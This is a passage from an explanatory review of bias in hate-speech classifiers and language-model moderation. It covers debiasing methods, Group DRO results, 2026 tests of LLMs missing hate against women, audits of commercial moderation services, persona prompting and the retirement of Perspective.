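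Swapped copies clearly worked best, except on race in BERT and RoBERTa. The gap between racial groups in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.2 to 1.9 points in BERT and from 1.1 to 3.8 in RoBERTa. Wang's group later found a similar problem with race, one of the few patterns that appear in both comparisons.

However, Elsafoury and colleagues built their test set by swapping groups in the same way as in the training data, and *Thesis Distillation* acknowledges that this could explain the winning method's result. Even without debiasing, the choice of test set made a large difference to the measured gaps between groups. Switching from the original comments to the swapped set reduced BERT's gap between women and men in the share of toxic comments caught from 11.1 to 3.6 points, but increased RoBERTa's gap between religions from 3.0 to 16.0 points.

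The researchers also concluded that differences in the number of comments about each group matter slightly more than differences in the share of those comments that are toxic. The evidence for this ranking is weak. They compared correlations such as 0.988 and 0.984, each calculated from three data points, and none of the correlations is statistically significant.

### Removing bias from word vectors

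Before BERT, most classifiers used static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Since these vectors contain stereotypes, researchers tried to remove them before training. Hard debiasing first finds a direction b that separates pairs such as "he" and "she". It then removes that direction from the vector w of every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse":

w′ = w − (w·b)b

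Here b has length 1, and w·b measures how far the word leans towards one group. The method also places the identity terms at equal distances from the neutral words. Soft debiasing only reduces the lean, so the vectors keep more of their original meaning.

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether this makes a classifier fairer. They applied both methods to three well-known sets of word vectors, then kept the vectors fixed while training a network that reads text word by word. They used 83,077 tweets labelled with the author's gender and race to check whether harmless posts by some groups were flagged more often. A second dataset of 44,671 posts, labelled with the targeted group, let them check whether the classifier missed more hate against some groups.

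Debiasing often removed much of the bias from the vectors. In one set, a measure of gender stereotypes fell from 0.53 to 0.22 with either method. But few changes in the classifiers' errors were statistically significant. Hard debiasing often reduced false flags on tweets by women relative to tweets by men, while soft debiasing tended to increase them. For hate against particular groups, the only significant changes came with vectors trained on Google News, where both methods made the classifier miss more hate against women relative to hate against men. These two results are weak, because their p-values were just over 0.04 and the researchers compared many groups and settings.

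Sun and colleagues see some promise in the method because classifiers whose vectors had better bias scores tended to miss less hate against women, Black people and Asian people, relative to the comparison groups. They also found posts that only the debiased classifiers caught, such as a joke implying that Chinese people are bad drivers. But they had looked for the posts whose scores rose most, so these examples can't show how often debiasing helps.

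The result fits an earlier experiment by Park's group, in which debiased word vectors barely changed the gaps unless the researchers also trained on swapped copies. A network can learn to associate a group with hate from its labelled posts even if its initial vectors don't contain that association.

### What the 2026 comparisons add

Newer work compares methods that give some groups more weight in training. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. One version gave comments from rare groups more weight. Another used Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight q of any group g on which the model has a high loss L:

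q_g ← q_g · exp(ηL_g)

Here η sets how fast the weights change, and a "group" combines an identity with a label, such as toxic comments about women. The table shows the results for comments that mention white people.

| | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Harmless comments scoring above 90% | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
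| Error rate above that for comments naming no group | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |

Both methods improved the BPSN AUC, the ranking measure that most closely tracks false flags on identity terms, for all eight groups tested. Both also lowered the BNSP AUC for every group with enough toxic comments to measure it, which means the classifiers became worse at ranking toxic comments about a group above harmless comments that don't mention it.

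The third row is more worrying for a platform that automatically deletes high-scoring comments. After ordinary training, the model scored almost no harmless comments about white people above 90%, but with reweighting or Group DRO it scored about one in ten that high. For harmless comments about gay people, the share rose from zero to 6.4% with reweighting and 3.2% with Group DRO. A ranking measure can therefore improve while the most confident mistakes become more common, although these figures come from fewer than 200 harmless comments per group.

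Many platforms rely on moderators to decide uncertain cases, and debiasing can interfere with that too. When the ordinary classifier left the least certain 30% of comments to moderators, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as more comments went to moderators, because the classifier's confidence no longer matched its accuracy. For comments mentioning white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more with all three versions, however many went to moderators.

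Ravuru and Srivastava found a related trade-off when they compared debiasing methods on Civil Comments. In their interpretation, stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity reduces false flags but makes the classifier miss more toxic comments about the same groups. A stronger base model didn't solve the problem either. RoBERTa outperformed BERT on a test of logical inference that catches models relying on shared words, but its accuracy on the worst-treated group in Civil Comments was 55.7%, about 3.3 points below BERT's.

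The best method can also depend on label quality. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) flipped some of the labels in Civil Comments and compared Group DRO with AFR, which trains a model and then adjusts it by giving extra weight to examples it predicts poorly. The table shows accuracy on the worst-treated group.

| Labels flipped | Group DRO | AFR |
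|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 57.2% | 65.4% |
| 30% | 50.1% | 63.3% |

Group DRO was ahead with the original labels but fell behind when a tenth of them were flipped at random. A mislabelled comment tends to have a high loss, so a method that concentrates on high losses can learn the annotators' mistakes. AFR avoided this partly because, on this dataset, its best settings gave nearly equal weight to every example. Real annotators make more mistakes about some groups and dialects than others, and the experiment doesn't show how well either method works with such uneven errors.

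## Do large language models still have the problem?

Large language models still have part of the problem. Wang and Song tested four of them in September 2026. None flagged many harmless mentions of a group, but two missed more hate against women than identical hate against other groups. Tests of older models and commercial moderation services found larger gaps, and found that systems often classify the same sentence differently. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

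### From training labels to written instructions

A fine-tuned classifier learns to identify hate speech from thousands of labelled posts, while a prompted language model relies on written instructions and its earlier training. The instructions can be very short. Wang and Song gave each model the term "hate_speech", two allowed labels and a sentence to classify, and asked for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief reason. Their main test included no definition or examples.

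Prompting a large language model, rather than training a classifier, removes one cause of bias. A keyword search can fill a training set with hostile posts about Muslims, but a prompted model has no training set for the task, so the search can't distort it directly. The model still learned from enormous amounts of online text, and its developers then trained it on judgements about harmful content. Either step could lead it to associate a group with hate.

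A written policy is also much easier to change than a set of labels. A company that decides to protect immigrants would have to relabel old posts to retrain a classifier, but with a language model it can add one word to the prompt. However, models interpret the same instructions differently. *xList-Hate* (2026), which proposes breaking the decision into a checklist, reports that language models often disagree markedly about the same content.

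Many companies use something between the two. OpenAI and Mistral offer moderation services that return a score for each category of harmful content, and Meta's Llama Guard 3, which Jin's team tested for bias between groups, is a language model fine-tuned for safety decisions. These systems learn from labelled examples, so the old cause of bias still applies to them. According to *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report by the European civil society law organisation ECNL, platforms use language models to remove posts automatically, flag them, detect suspicious behaviour and notify users.

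### Hate against women, excused as personal dislike

Wang and Song used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical versions for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. On 24 and 25 September 2026 they ran the sentences through DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. On the full suite, all four exceeded 95% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless sentences passed.

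The researchers compared groups by excess error, which is a model's error rate for one group minus its average error rate for the other six on the same templates. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or 9.2%. Its excess error was 8.3 points, so it missed an average of about 0.9% of the same statements when they were about the other groups.

| | Balanced accuracy | Hateful statements about women missed, of 325 | Excess, in points (95% interval) | Excess with a definition in the prompt |
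|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 30 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 16 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 6 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 2 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | – |

The gap is in the same direction as in 2021 but far smaller. That year, a fine-tuned BERT missed more than half of the hateful statements about women. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for hate against immigrants than for hate against the other groups. It classified one hostile sentence about immigrants in government as commentary on immigration policy.

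The models' written reasons suggest that they miss some hate speech because they treat it as personal dislike. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike and not hate speech. It labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech, giving strong aversion towards a group as the reason. Wang and Song used a program to search the reasons for set phrases and found this contrast in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, 9 of DeepSeek's 16 and 4 of GLM's 6.

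There are two reasons for some caution about these counts. As the researchers acknowledge, the reasons a language model gives may not reflect how it reached its decision, so they are better evidence of its stated standard than of the one it applies. The search is also slightly uneven because, according to its published description, it counts "toward a woman" as a sign that the model treated the remark as personal but has no equivalent phrase for a Muslim or an immigrant.

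Some of the models' distinctions may also have a basis in ordinary English. People say "that woman" just to identify someone, as they would say "that man", whereas someone who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention the group. A reader could reasonably find "that trans person" more suggestive of group hatred. But this can't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which doesn't refer to an individual. The models also don't consistently treat personal abuse as non-hateful. All four mislabelled the same 26 sentences in the full suite, and 24 of those were abuse of individuals or of targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck counts as non-hateful.

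The gap for women is probably not random error. When Hy4 missed a statement, it tended to miss the misspelt versions too, with a correlation of 0.55 between the errors. Wang and Song interpret this as a sign of a stable fault. The correlation also means the 30 misses represent fewer than 30 separate failures. The published intervals treat the templates as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

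### Adding the definition

The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt and repeated the test. The definition lists ten protected characteristics, including sex. If the gap existed only because the models were unsure whether women count as a protected group, the definition should have closed it.

Hy4's excess error for women fell by 1.5 points and DeepSeek's by 1.8, but neither change was statistically significant. The intervals include both no improvement and an improvement of about 4 points, which would close most of DeepSeek's gap. DeepSeek's misses fell from 16 to 9, but in 8 of those 9 it still described the hostility as personal when giving its reason. Hy4 did the same in 20 of its 27 remaining misses.

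The definition had a clearer, harmful effect on the classification of statements about immigrants. It lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status. With the definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that the list didn't mention immigrants. Its excess error for the group rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A company that replaces training labels with a written policy therefore has to check what the policy leaves out, since a model may apply an omission more strictly than intended.

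### What remains of the false flags

False flags on neutral mentions were rare, and most of the apparent differences between groups came from reclaimed slurs. The largest raw gap in the test was GLM's on sentences about Black people, where reclaimed slurs accounted for eight of the 13 false flags.

The test has only 96 harmless templates, so one extra false flag raises a group's rate by about one percentage point. GLM's excess false-flag rate for Black people is 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The test can rule out gaps as large as those found in 2021, but not a gap of a few points. Because the models are highly accurate overall, any bias shared by all seven groups can only be small.

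MiniMax also did better than Perspective on sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. It wrongly flagged 27 of 173 (16%), compared with 84% for Perspective in the original HateCheck study. In some of its reasons, MiniMax identified the text as a quotation but flagged it anyway. These errors affected all groups about equally.

Sending uncertain cases to human moderators would catch some of the remaining mistakes, but not with every model. GLM and DeepSeek usually reported lower confidence when they were wrong. MiniMax reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its errors.

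All of these results come from template sentences, not real posts. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data. The four models are also low-cost ones from Chinese developers, tested in English on a Western benchmark. Larger models, or models from other countries, could do better or worse.

### Different systems, different decisions

A platform's choice of model can matter as much as the group a post names. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each hostile sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added an insult, sometimes followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences. The researchers gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see what each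 model would count as hateful on its own. The systems date from 2024, so the results for particular products are out of date.

The table shows the average score, from 0 to 1, that six of the systems gave to the same hostile sentences about two groups.

| | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
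| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. That overstates how often the systems would make different decisions, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in each. OpenAI's service flagged text that scored above about 0.40, while Mistral's flagged text that scored above 0.629. Perspective's score measures toxicity, which isn't the same as hate.

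Differences within one system are easier to interpret, but they aren't always due to bias. OpenAI's service scored hostility towards Christians almost twice as high as the same hostility towards "woke people", but most definitions of hate speech protect religion and not political outlook. Averages for whole categories are even less informative. Sexual orientation had the highest, at 0.822, but some of the "groups" in the study are slurs, which would raise the score of any sentence.

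Fasching and Lelkes also asked the language models for a score and a yes-or-no decision. For each group, they estimated the score at which "yes" became more likely than "no". With Mistral Large, this cut-off was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asian people and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Applying one cut-off to the model's scores would therefore produce different decisions from using its yes-or-no answers. For some slurs, the estimated cut-off for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was close to zero, but these estimates rest on little data because the models called almost every sentence with such a slur hateful.

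On friendly sentences without slurs, most systems gave average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. This is partly because the list of groups includes white nationalists. Mistral's service scored praise of them above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.02. Many platforms ban praise of hateful organisations, so it is debatable which score is wrong.

The systems' scores differed most on friendly sentences that contain a slur, such as "All … are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Neither system can distinguish reclaimed from derogatory use, because the sentence contains no information about the speaker. Moderation based on Claude's scores would remove posts by members of the group who use the word among themselves, while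 moderation based on OpenAI's scores would let other people use it in sentences that sound friendly.

### Commercial moderation services

Websites without their own moderation team often pay for a ready-made service. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows results for three of the four datasets used. Civil Comments contains long reader comments, HateXplain contains short, openly hostile posts, and ToxiGen contains sentences generated by GPT-3 that mostly express hate without insults. Each pair of figures gives the share of harmless texts flagged and the share of hateful texts missed.

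| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI is probably wrong. Half of the ToxiGen sentences are hateful, so its published accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply that it missed about 54% of the hate. Its published F1 score also fits 54%. If 54% is right, Amazon's and OpenAI's services did about equally well on implicit hate, and both missed more than half of it.

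Perspective would have caught many more of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen with a lower threshold, which is a simpler fix than retraining. It missed three quarters of them at a threshold of 50%, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on choosing a threshold.

The errors varied by target group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the sentences were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. Overall, the services wrongly flagged texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people especially often, and they often missed hate against disabled people.

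To test whether the identity terms caused this, the researchers swapped minority terms with the corresponding majority terms in about 35,000 sentences. Most minority terms raised the score, and terms for LGBTQIA+ people did so in every service and both sets of sentences. "Gay" caused one of the largest increases, adding 0.24 on average. Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

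Google's service falsely flagged many texts about Muslims but showed no large bias against the word "Muslim" itself in the swap test. Hartmann's group suggests that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false flags.

Two of the researchers also read 928 false flags and 1,086 misses, using attribution scores to see which words had driven each decision. In 27% of Microsoft's false flags, the text was neutral and an identity term was the main cause. The share was 15% to 20% for Amazon, Google and OpenAI, and 6% for Perspective. These are shares of each service's false flags, so they don't show which service made such mistakes most often. The two researchers also disagreed with some labels, judging that 13% of Perspective's "false" flags were on text that was hateful.

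The audit covers older versions of these services, and most of the companies disclosed little about the models behind them. It shows that the problem had reached commercial products by 2024, years after researchers first described it, but not whether the companies have fixed it since.

### Giving the model a persona

In 2025 several researchers tried to make language models fairer by having them answer as a member of the targeted group. The idea comes from evidence that human annotators' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they call hateful. If outsiders overlook some hate, a model that answers as an insider might catch it.

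Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested this on 1,200 ToxiGen sentences about six groups. In the simple version, the prompt gave the model an annotator's identity, such as Muslim or, for comparison, Catholic. In the detailed version, the system searched Wikipedia for background on the sentence and used it to write a life story for the annotator. The table averages the published results for Gemini 2.0 Flash over the six groups.

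| | F1 | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 70.5 | 6.7% | 49.7% |
| Simple, member of the group | 65.8 | 4.3% | 59.3% |
| Simple, outsider | 63.0 | 4.0% | 63.6% |
| Detailed, member of the group | 73.8 | 8.4% | 42.2% |
| Detailed, outsider | 70.7 | 8.9% | 46.4% |

On average, the model caught more hate when it simulated insiders than when it simulated outsiders. But it had a higher F1 with no persona than with either simple persona for all six groups, which contradicts the researchers' remark that the no-persona model typically fell between the two. A platform that added a one-line persona to its prompt would have missed about 10 more hateful sentences in every 100.

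The detailed personas did better, perhaps because they included background information about the topic rather than because of their identity. Even the detailed outsider matched the model with no persona. Giving the model the same background without a persona would separate the two effects. For sentences about Muslims and Jewish people, the detailed insider still had a lower F1 than the model with no persona.

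The personas also did not make protection more equal across groups. Without a persona, the share of hate missed ranged from 33% for hate against Black people to 62% for hate against Mexican people, a gap of 29 points. With detailed insider personas, the share ranged from 27% to 60%, a gap of 33 points.

The life stories also contain opinions that can determine the model's answer. For a post arguing that people born abroad should not be allowed to live in the United States, the system generated a devout Catholic woman from a small town who "is wary of unchecked immigration". A model playing her is less likely to call the post hateful, but this difference reflects the system's stereotype of rural Catholics, not evidence about how they judge such posts. Gajewska and colleagues warn that personas can reinforce stereotypes.

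Personas that have nothing to do with the targeted group can change decisions just as much. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) assigned four small open models the 16 personality types of the Myers-Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that sorts people by four either-or traits. On about 20,600 of the tweets from 2017, switching from one personality to another changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer for up to 63% of tweets. The two types with the largest disagreement differ in only one trait, and with one of them the model leaned towards "yes" on every tweet.

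People's answers also varied with their personality type, but less than the models' did. In the same study, 293 people each judged 20 tweets, and the strictest type labelled 67.5% of them as hate speech on average. Self-described "feeling" types tended to label more tweets hateful, whereas in the models, "thinking" and "judging" personas raised confidence in a hate label. The personas therefore didn't reproduce the human pattern, and anyone who uses them in place of real annotators could get the direction of a difference wrong.

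Earlier work had already found this sensitivity. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues found that two language models' labels varied when the models were asked to imitate people with different personal attributes, and that naming a region brought the labels closer to the judgements of people who live there. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) instead added explicit or implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to the text being judged. Some of the labels from four language models flipped, and the share that flipped depended on the ethnicity. This result is a warning about dialect bias. Telling a model who is speaking might help it recognise a reclaimed slur, but it also gives the model a new basis for treating speakers unequally.

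### What platforms are moving to

Google's Jigsaw unit will shut down Perspective, the best-known of the older tools, after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to progress in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offers customers no direct help with moving to another system. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann's audit.

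Researchers will also lose Perspective API, which many have used to measure how toxic a website or a language model's output is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for all of this work. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the published tests of its bias or compare a new model with it on new sentences.

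Meta has announced that it will use more advanced AI models for moderation. It expects them to catch more violating content and to work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, though the claim could also mean 98% of the languages used online. The Oversight Board is an independent body of experts that can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that such models could reduce wrongful removals and spare human reviewers from the worst material. They also warn of built-in biases and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want regular audits based on actual performance and urge Meta to publish its test results.

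The Oversight Board has since begun work on guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1, announces research into how platforms can use language models while protecting free expression and reducing harm. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, replied with a public comment on coded language. One example is an emoji that stands for Jewish people because its name sounds similar. Even a model that no longer over-flags identity terms could miss a post that uses this emoji, because the post contains no such term.

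Published tests lag behind the models that platforms might now adopt. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, as well as Perspective and open classifiers for languages such as Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. GPT-5.1 was a leading model when the researchers chose it, but OpenAI has since released newer ones. Testing those with Wang and Song's method would be inexpensive, because it needs only 2,947 short sentences and one prompt.
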